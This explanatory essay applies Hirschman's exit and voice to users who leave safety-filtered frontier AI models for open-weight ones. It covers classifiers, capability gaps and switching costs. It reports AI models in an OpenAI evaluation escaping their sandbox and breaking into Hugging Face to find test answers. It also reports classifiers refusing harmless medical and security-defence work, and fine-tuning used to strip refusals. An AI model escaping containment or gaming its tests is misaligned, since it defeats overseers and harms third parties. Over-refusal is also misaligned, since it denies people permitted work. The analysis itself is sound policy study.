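# User exit to open-weight models as a limit on how strict frontier safety policies can be

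## What do exit and voice mean for people who use AI models?

Companies that sell access to the most capable AI models restrict what those models will do, chiefly to keep them from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The restrictions also block some harmless work. Users who run into them can often switch to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. This may limit how strict the companies, and the governments that regulate them, can be. The usual terms for such situations come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1970 that people who find that a product, an organisation or a state has got worse may leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice.

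In June 2026 Mike Famulare, principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that a safety filter on Claude Fable 5, then the AI company Anthropic's newest public model, was blocking inputs like "Hello". According to The Register's story *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, the filter switched him to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the first turn of "essentially every session". Presumably something other than the greeting triggered it. Famulare complained in public, but another user might have put up with Opus 4.8 or downloaded a model without such a filter.

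### Open-weight and closed models

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code. Scientists need those missing parts to reproduce a model, but a user who only wants to get away from a filter can run and alter the model with the weights alone.

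The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access to AI models. It classes the first four as closed: models that no outsider can use, models that people can use only through an application such as a chatbot, models that accept requests from other software through an interface called an API, and models that customers can also fine-tune, or train further on their own examples. A closed model stays on machines that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can monitor or restrict its use, or withdraw the model. The other three levels range from downloadable weights to weights, data and code released with no restrictions on use.

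People who download a model's weights can run them on a rented cloud machine or on their own hardware, where no outside company needs to see their requests. But many people who use open-weight models never download the weights, because the larger models need expensive hardware and it is simpler to pay a host, a company that runs the model and sells its answers. Much like a closed provider, a host can keep logs, filter requests, ask for identification or stop offering the model. However, it doesn't have the only copy of the weights, so if it filters too much, another host can offer the same model, and a determined customer can run it without a host. Moving to an open-weight model may therefore free a user from all outside supervision or only change who supervises them.

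### The layers of a frontier safety policy

A frontier safety policy is the set of rules that a developer or government applies to the most capable models about what they may do, for whom, and after which tests. It usually includes several layers of safeguards. A closed model provider's safeguards no longer apply to a user who leaves, so it matters whether an open-weight model can have equivalent ones that still work after people download it.

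When a user downloads a model, its trained refusals come with it, because the training that produces them changes the weights. But they are easy to remove. Bengio and colleagues report that malicious users can undo them by fine-tuning, and Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident while fine-tuning for another purpose. Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them, and for those users the refusals stay in force. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this is ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, although it may also remove some useful abilities. Of all the safeguards, filtering probably survives a download best, because the model has less dangerous knowledge for a user to unlock.

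Safety classifiers are separate from a model's weights. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and triggers either a block or a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. At launch, Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. In Anthropic's own applications, Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Through the API, they were refused unless the customer had switched fallback on. Anthropic's help page lists some requests as blocked outright, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. These classifiers run on the provider's servers. The developer of an open-weight model may publish a classifier to go with it, and a host may run one, but a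 person who runs the weights alone decides whether to use one.

Classifiers can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and Anthropic chose to accept more of the first error. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) sorts requests into clearly harmful, dual-use and benign. Dual-use requests serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For instance, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work that isolated the toxic components of snake venom. Fable 5's biology classifier blocked harmful and dual-use requests, plus a safety margin of requests that were very likely benign. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks or downgrades is a false positive. Anthropic wrote that it knowingly launched the model with almost all biology blocked because the alternative was to hold it back from everyone for weeks or months.

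Vetted access gives lighter safeguards to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It later opened a verification programme for life scientists. A host could run a similar scheme for an open-weight model, but when people run the model on their own computers, there is no account and no provider to check who they are.

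Developers can still attach licence conditions to open weights and take violators to court, but they have to find the violators first. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

In a staged release, a developer gives progressively larger groups access to a model and watches for trouble at each stage. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic went from a version for a handful of organisations to a public one in less than three months. Within days of the launch, Anthropic could suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, and later restore them with an additional classifier. Developers of open-weight models can also stage access until they publish the weights, but after that nobody can suspend the copies on other people's machines.

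Governments also have less control over open-weight models than over closed ones. An order to a closed provider can change or end a service for all its users at once. With open weights, a government can act on the developer before release, and on hosts and the sites that distribute models afterwards. Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face significantly hinders casual malicious users. More motivated users can still look for a copy elsewhere.

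### Hirschman's terms

*Exit, voice, and loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) examines how customers, members and citizens respond to decline in firms, organisations and states, and how their responses might lead to recovery. Exit means leaving, which costs a firm revenue. Voice means raising the grievance with management through complaint, protest or negotiation. Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit and so gives voice time to work. Famulare's complaint was voice. A colleague who deleted the application and installed an open-weight model would be exiting, and one who stayed with Opus 4.8 in the belief that Anthropic would soon fix the filter would be showing loyalty. Software users can also exit partially. For example, a laboratory might keep Fable 5 for programming and send its virology questions to a model on its own server.

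In a 1974 essay, reprinted as *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1980), Hirschman took back part of the account in the book of the same name. The book had assumed that anyone who felt no loyalty could generally leave without loss. Hirschman pointed out that some firms spend considerable time and money teaching a specialised supplier what they need, and would have to do so again if they switched. A company that has built its tools and working habits around one AI model is in much the same position, so it has a reason to complain before it leaves.

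Hirschman also argued in the essay that customers go elsewhere when a firm's food tastes worse but protest when it endangers health, because the public interest is at stake and some people find taking part in the protest rewarding in itself. This distinction is hard to apply to AI safeguards, because the measure that users complain about is itself meant to protect the public. A vaccine researcher who objects to a biology filter can appeal to the public interest, and so can someone who wants the filter kept.

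Strictness, meaning how much a policy blocks, degrades or burdens use, explains only some of the movement to open-weight models. People also leave because a downloaded model may be cheaper, or because a firm may not want its documents on someone else's server. These reasons can overlap with strictness. For example, Anthropic required its business customers to let it keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, to detect attacks and reduce false positives. A law firm that left over this rule would be leaving both to protect its privacy and because of a safety policy.

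### A loss that only some users feel

In Hirschman's basic case, the product gets worse for everybody, even if some customers mind more than others. Stricter safeguards spread the loss less evenly, and most Fable 5 users had little to notice. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

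People who asked Fable 5 medical questions had many chances to notice its safety filter. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 questions from a public collection of health searches into the model during its first days. The classifier sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8. These included 32 of the 36 questions about cancer, such as "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" but not "Does a lump mean cancer?", and only one of the 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment. In another 21 cases, a safety interruption cut Fable 5 off after it had begun to answer.

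These figures are compatible with Anthropic's because the company counted sessions of every kind, while Adiniaev and colleagues counted single questions in a field full of biological vocabulary. Their sample was the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which over-represents some kinds of wording, but reweighting it to match the full collection barely changed the overall rate. They did not record what Opus 4.8 answered, so the study measures how often people lost the better model, not how often they went without help. Nobody independently judged that every question was harmless, though asking whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips seems to pose little danger. The classifier diverted that question but let through the same one about high blood pressure.

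The burden also shifts as a provider revises its filters. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model in its tests. Patients and students probably gained the most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, so the remaining burden fell mainly on specialists. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

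Whether any of this counts as decline depends on the comparison. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 on the day Fable 5 launched was still getting the best public Claude model of the day before. The biologist was worse off only compared with what Fable 5 gave other people, or with what a rival model might give. Programmers have a better claim to decline in Hirschman's sense, because the classifier that Anthropic added when it brought Fable 5 back flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

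All of this assumes that users can tell when a model's answers are restricted. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic at first planned to degrade some answers about building advanced AI models without telling the user, but dropped the plan within days after an outcry. Users who don't know about a restriction can still become dissatisfied and leave, but they can hardly complain about the restriction itself.

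Even when users leave openly, a provider may learn little from it. Adiniaev and colleagues put the same 500 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model from Google. It answered 218 of the 243 that Fable 5 had diverted, so a frustrated user could usually get a reply without turning to an open-weight model. But it declined 70 of the 257 that Fable 5's filter had initially let through. Hirschman described this kind of market, in which dissatisfied customers switch between equally unsatisfactory suppliers. Each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so its total may not fall. A complaint like Famulare's, which identifies the component at fault and when it acts, is far more useful to an engineer than what Hirschman called the "bareness and blankness of silent exit".

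The biggest difference from Hirschman's case is that AI safeguards also affect people who are not customers. Anthropic justified the biology filter by the risk that someone would use Fable 5 to develop a biological weapon. If the filter works, it benefits potential victims, most of whom will never know. They cannot use exit, because switching to another AI model would not protect them from an attacker. They can still use voice, mostly through governments. So when users push a provider to relax a safeguard, the change may restore quality for those users but make other people less safe.

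### Two separate limits

Exit could limit how strict safety policies can be in two ways. First, a provider loses revenue when users leave, whether or not they meant any harm, and it can afford to lose only so many. Second, a safeguard achieves less if the people it stops do the same harm with another model. The displacement rate is the share of the intended reduction in harm that is lost this way. Suppose a filter would prevent 100 harmful acts if nobody could go elsewhere, but 30 of them happen anyway with a downloaded model. The displacement rate is then 30%, and the filter still prevents 70 harmful acts.

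The rate depends partly on how good the alternatives are. Anthropic argued that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities that no other source offered. If so, an attacker who moves to a weaker model loses those capabilities, and the filter keeps some of its value until the alternatives catch up. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones.

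The two limits, lost revenue and harm moving to open-weight models, need not take effect at the same time. A provider loses money if a thousand oncology nurses cancel their subscriptions, but no harm moves with them. If one capable attacker switches to a downloaded model, the loss won't show up in the provider's accounts, even though the filter may have lost much of its purpose. A company that tracks only subscriptions could therefore loosen a safeguard that still works or keep one that no longer protects anyone.

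## How easy is it to leave a closed model for a downloadable one?

A user who switches from a closed model to an open-weight one loses whatever the closed model does better, and switching takes money, time and skill. Researchers usually express the loss in ability, called the capability gap, in months. If an open-weight model released in December performs as well as the best closed model of the previous June, the gap is six months.

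### The gap in cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in these abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate is based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were candidates for the leading open-weight model when they were released.

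The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. Eighteen need only a technical background, while eight would normally take someone with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

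The open-weight models were further behind on longer tasks. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack unaided. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get even as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was never at the cyber frontier. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they could not sustain a long plan. It gives these results less weight than those from short tasks because it has far fewer ranges.

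Two closed models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps, and they had not done so by then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was significantly below the newest closed models.

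Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed similarly on three new ranges, although neither finished the hardest one. Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, and AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a slightly larger gap, using a different index and a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3.

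### The gap in general ability

Measurements of general ability differ more. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It then averaged the time between the two dates.

CAISI (2026) uses a method from school testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. Fitting the abilities and difficulties to all the results together gives each model a single score. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task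 were more than ten times as high. Two months later, CAISI used a similar method in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent figures. It uses the Progress Index, a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a public closed model had reached its score.

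| Measured by | Period | Open-weight model | Closed model at the same level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | best available each day | varies | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

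Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with closed models about two months old. CAISI, which included tests that are not public, put it eight months behind. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern within a single evaluation. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, it scored 91.4% to Opus 4.8's 90.9%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 41.7% to Opus 4.8's 60.7%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. A plausible reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them harder towards public tests. Epoch AI gives the same reason for thinking its own figure is too low.

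Epoch AI is also lenient in counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. If the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher, the average gap would be six months.

The gap also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 at its October launch on Artificial Analysis' other scale, the Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and three points behind Opus 5.5. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

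Even for old models, estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the measure used. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched OpenAI's GPT-4o when it came out in July 2024, which put it only 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* says Llama 3.1 405B caught up with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o that December.

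The private tests are probably the better guide for a user deciding whether to leave, because no developer has tuned a model to that user's own work. They suggest that switching would set the user back six months or more on demanding tasks, although they predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may have reduced the gap. Epoch AI also notes that closed developers hold back some of their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead. That matters to governments and people defending networks, but it doesn't add to what ordinary users lose by leaving, because they never had access to the withheld models.

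### What it costs to move

Few people can run the best open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Its weights take up three terabytes at eight bits per parameter, and even at four bits they would fill eleven of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. CAISI ran the smaller GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with H200s and newer chips. A good gaming computer can run only a much smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A home user may therefore be closer to a year behind the frontier than three months.

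People who pay a host instead have many to choose from. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, a service that sends software's requests to the model the customer picks. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Competition between hosts pushes the price of an open-weight model towards the cost of running it.

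Hosts and closed providers both charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written on Moonshot's own service. Willison notes that this is half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI. Models with the same price per token can still cost different amounts for the same job, because some write far more than others. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model produced 150 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 87 million.

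Customers can expect to save money by leaving a premium closed model for a downloadable one, but they may save nothing if they leave a budget model. AISI estimated that a long cyber-range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But when CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar ability, DeepSeek was less expensive on five of seven benchmarks and up to 41% more expensive on the other two.

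For programmers, the connection is easy to change. Many hosts accept OpenAI's request format, and Willison reached Kimi K3.1 Pro with a single command that gave a web address, a key and the model's name. Getting equally good work out of the new model can take longer. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also had to reproduce some of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set up the model correctly. A company with hundreds of prompts, each adjusted over months to suit one closed model, would have to retest them all.

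Agent software, which lets a model use tools and carry out many steps in a row, adds to the work of switching. Some of it works best with models from the company that makes it. Small differences in how models call tools can break a long job, even if they wouldn't matter when switching chatbots. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also suggests that closed developers may pull ahead in one technical area by training directly on user feedback, which developers who only publish weights don't receive.

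People who use a chatbot rather than an API have fewer technical problems when they switch, but they may lose more that is personal to them, such as years of conversations, saved projects, connections to their email and calendar, and whatever the service has remembered about them. They can export the old conversations as a file, but the new model will not automatically use them.

At a company, someone usually has to approve the switch. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and some companies will not use them even on their own servers, where no data would go to China. By Raschka's figures, this leaves those companies with a weaker model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed frontier in December, twice as far behind as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A security team may also worry about agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides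 instructions in an email or document that the model will read. CAISI found GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models it had tested, but less resistant than the American closed models.

### Leaving in part, or only preparing to

In a full exit, a user moves everything and cancels the old service, and so faces all of these obstacles at once. In a partial exit, the user faces them only for the tasks that move, and can start with the easiest. Interconnects predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, where a company runs the same narrow job thousands of times, can check the results and cares a lot about price. The same company might keep a closed model for its programmers.

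Partial exit also lowers the standard an open-weight model has to meet. For questions that Fable 5's classifier had diverted, it only had to be better than the fallback, Opus 4.8. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in July in a general text ranking by Arena, a company that has people compare models' answers, and cost 40% less. The ranking reflects general preferences, not skill in virology or security, and GLM-5.2 was still well behind Opus 4.8 in CAISI's cyber tests that month. Even so, open-weight models may already have matched Opus 4.8 on many diverted questions. To keep these users, a provider could offer a better fallback without loosening the classifier.

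A company can also keep an open-weight model in reserve. It downloads the weights or signs up with a host, tests the model on its own work and continues to use the closed one. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, which makes it valuable to customers affected by the suspension of Fable 5 in June. Keeping a reserve takes some staff time because the tests have to be repeated as models change, but it shortens any later move from months to days and gives the company bargaining power. Reserve models don't show up in usage statistics because they handle almost no traffic.

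### How many people use open-weight models?

Nagle and Yue collected OpenRouter's daily figures from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens even though they cost about six times as much as open models on average, and they brought in about 96% of the revenue. Many customers chose a closed model when a cheaper open one had better benchmark scores. Moving those customers to the higher-scoring open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%.

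Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty or lack of information kept these customers on closed models, but they could not separate the causes. Technical difficulty seems an unlikely explanation on OpenRouter, which is designed to make switching easy. Some customers may not have been overpaying. Nagle and Yue judged performance largely by public benchmarks, which tend to overstate open models' performance, so a closed model that scored worse may have done better at the customer's actual work.

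Since then the shares on OpenRouter have reversed. In a 2026 snapshot, open-weight models handled 69% of the tokens that went to models identifiable as open or closed. Open-weight models' share of spending is certainly smaller. If they still cost about a sixth as much per token as closed models, 69% of the tokens would account for only about a quarter of the spending. That share may be higher, because the best open-weight models are no longer that cheap. Traffic also surges after each launch, when developers try the new model, and some of them do not stay.

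OpenRouter had over 4 million developers in November 2025, most of whom build software on top of models and chose a platform made for comparing and swapping them. Nagle and Yue put its market share at just under 1% and think it probably over-represents people inclined to use open models. If so, the 2025 figures overstated the use of open models in the wider market, and the 2026 figures may too. The change from 20% to 69% could also come partly from new customers who joined because they wanted open models, in which case it overstates how many people left a closed provider.

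The rest of the market is harder to measure. Nagle and Yue left out subscription chatbots, which most consumers use to access AI and which generally do not let users change the underlying model. Large companies that worry about security often buy directly from a closed provider, so their spending bypasses OpenRouter. Others run open-weight models on their own machines, and no outsider counts those tokens. Overall, open-weight models still handle only a fraction of AI use, and their share is highest where customers can switch most easily.

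These figures don't include developers' reasons for switching. A developer who moves a million routine requests to DeepSeek to save money looks the same in the data as one who moves them because a classifier kept blocking them. The rise of open models on OpenRouter is therefore good evidence that developers can leave closed models, but much weaker evidence that safeguards are why they leave.

### How credible is the threat?

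A developer who pays by the token can credibly threaten to leave. Changing the connection takes minutes, testing a modest application might take a few days, and the developer can move just the requests that a safeguard interferes with. The threat is weaker when the developer runs agents that work for hours without supervision, because open-weight models have done worst on long tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's newest ranges suggest that closed models' advantage on these tasks lasts months rather than years.

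A large firm's threat to leave altogether is less believable, at least in the short run. By the time it had approved a new supplier, retested its prompts and retrained its staff, the closed provider might have released another model or fixed the filter. A threat to move part of its work is much more believable, especially if the firm already has a tested model in reserve. A firm that refuses Chinese models has less bargaining power, because it would give up about six months of progress instead of three.

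Casual users can easily leave a closed provider, but they seldom switch to a model they run themselves. Their computers cannot run the best open-weight models, and someone annoyed by how Fable 5 handles health questions can more easily open Gemini. A strict provider therefore loses these users mainly to other closed providers, and the pressure on it would weaken if all closed providers adopted similar filters.

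## Which users leave first?

Hirschman expected the customers who care most about quality to leave first when a product gets worse. One example in his 1970 book is a declining public school, where the parents who care most about education soon move their children to private schools and the parents who care less stay. A new fee at the same school might drive out different families, because people leave over price when a product was barely worth the money to them. Customers may leave over quality even if the product was worth far more to them than it cost, because demanding customers lose more from the same decline.

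Which customers leave first depends on the alternative. A private school is better and more expensive than a failing public one, so it attracts demanding parents. If the only alternative is cheaper and worse, demanding customers lose the most by switching, and Hirschman expected them to stay longer than others.

A safeguard lowers a closed model's quality on particular tasks, so the same person can have good reason to leave for one task and stay for the rest. Open-weight models are usually cheaper than the best closed models and somewhat worse, so people who care about quality should be the last to leave when nothing is blocked. On a blocked task, however, an open-weight model only has to be better than a refusal or the fallback.

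### Blocked tasks and the skill to move them

Suppose a user sends N requests a month to a closed model, and a safeguard blocks a share b of them. A full answer is worth v to the user, the fallback's answer is worth f × v (f is zero if the provider refuses outright), and an open-weight model's answer is worth o × v. Ignoring prices, the user gains N × b × v × (o − f) a month by moving the blocked requests to the open-weight model. The user should move them if this gain exceeds the switching cost divided by the number of months the move will last.

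The first users to leave should therefore be those who can switch easily and have many blocked requests that matter to them. Skill makes switching easier and also helps the user get good work out of a weaker model, which raises o. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reported in 2026 that open-weight models were speeding up offensive hacking for expert users, although attackers could not just ask one to run a whole campaign. A nurse may have as many blocked requests as a hacker but no time to set up another model, and will probably put up with the fallback or try a different chatbot.

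Price, unlike refusals, can drive away users whose requests the safeguard lets through. Moving such a request to an open-weight model loses v × (1 − o) in quality, where v is the value of the closed model's answer and o is the fraction of that value the open-weight answer provides, and saves the difference in price. If o is 80%, a security analyst who sends 200 requests a month, each worth $5, and has 80 of them refused gains $320 a month by moving those 80. Moving the other 120 would lose $1 each to save perhaps 20 cents, so the analyst keeps the closed model for those. A company that sorts 100,000 emails a month, at a value of 2 cents each, has no refusals. It loses 0.4 cents per email by moving and saves, say, 0.5 cents, so it moves everything. A small price cut would keep the email company without changing the analyst's decision, while a looser filter would bring back the analyst's refused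 requests but wouldn't keep the email company.

The algebra does not include users' intentions. Someone planning a cyberattack also has many blocked requests that are very important to them, so the first users to leave may include both the people a safeguard is meant to stop and the professionals whose work looks similar.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

The best-documented move of this kind took place in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the entry to a malicious dataset, whose hidden code ran on one of the company's machines because of two flaws in its data-processing software. The agent gained deeper control of that machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud systems, and moved into several internal clusters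 over a weekend. The attack involved many thousands of small actions.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events from an intrusion. It wanted to know the order of events, which credentials the intruder had touched, and which actions were decoys. The team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It noted that this also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

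Nobody at Hugging Face knew which model was attacking them. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the incident's post-mortem, later explained in a commentary for the security-training institute SANS that the attack came from an OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with their refusals of hacking requests reduced. The models found a previously unknown flaw in their sandbox's only network connection, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The intrusion lasted about four days. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because responders could not tell leftover test code from real hidden malware.

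Hugging Face fits the prediction closely. The closed models were nearly useless for this task, the company needed an answer urgently, and GLM-5.2 had come out only a month before. The company also had the hardware and a staff who work with open-weight models every day, so it could switch about as easily as any victim could. A hospital under the same attack would have had just as much reason to switch but much less ability to do so.

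Hugging Face made only a partial exit. It moved one job, and nothing in its account suggests that it stopped using closed models for other work. It also complained to the providers concerned as it left, and a few days later OpenAI admitted it to a vetted programme. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", a sentence that many people who cited the case left out. It recommended that defenders have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

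Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that attackers ignore guardrails, that defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. As Forlini points out, Delangue's business is built around open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before. The incident supports only part of his argument. A safeguard did drive a defender away, but the attacker was a pair of closed models whose developer had loosened their refusals, so the incident provides no evidence that attackers move to open-weight models.

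Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, makes a more careful version of the point in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). He says a safety regime puts defenders at a disadvantage if it restricts them while capable models remain available to attackers. His claim is about what attackers could do, so it holds whichever model they used in July.

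### Other people who work on security

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera, had a similar experience without an emergency. Ng's *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) describes a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent that his team had just released. The team first tried Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's coding tool mapped possible lines of attack and then refused to go further, while Anthropic's tried to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. In the terms used above, the team judged o to be higher than f, although Ng doesn't compare the results. He also campaigns for open-weight models, and the tool he switched to was OpenWorker itself.

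Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports several reasons that professional security researchers give for moving to open-weight models. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, complains of inconsistent answers and limits that change almost daily, even in programmes that give vetted researchers more freedom. He says this pushes serious researchers towards models they can run locally, such as GLM. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says that asking a model to exploit a bug can be a key step in confirming that the bug is real and worth fixing. Safeguards therefore often affect defenders, because they send the same prompt as attackers.

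Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense, has a different motive for using local models. His team uses frontier models for reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code). It prefers local models for finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, because a sensitive flaw might leak from the cloud or end up in a future model's training data. Stagno finds the vetted programmes patronising too, but a looser filter would not bring the exploit work back to frontier models. Any count of researchers who use local models would include both him and Thompson without showing their different motives.

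Price also makes it harder to tell why users leave. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic work and cost roughly half as much to run. It also cited tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which the model matched leading American models. A security firm that switched that summer could have done so to save money, to escape a filter, or both.

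Many people complain but do nothing more. A senior engineer who blogs as techtipsy asked Claude to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found one that needed a single changed line, but then the safeguards stopped the work. His post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) points out that criminals use models without safeguards. The post is a strong sign of dissatisfaction, but the provider could not tell from it whether he had left.

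### Biologists

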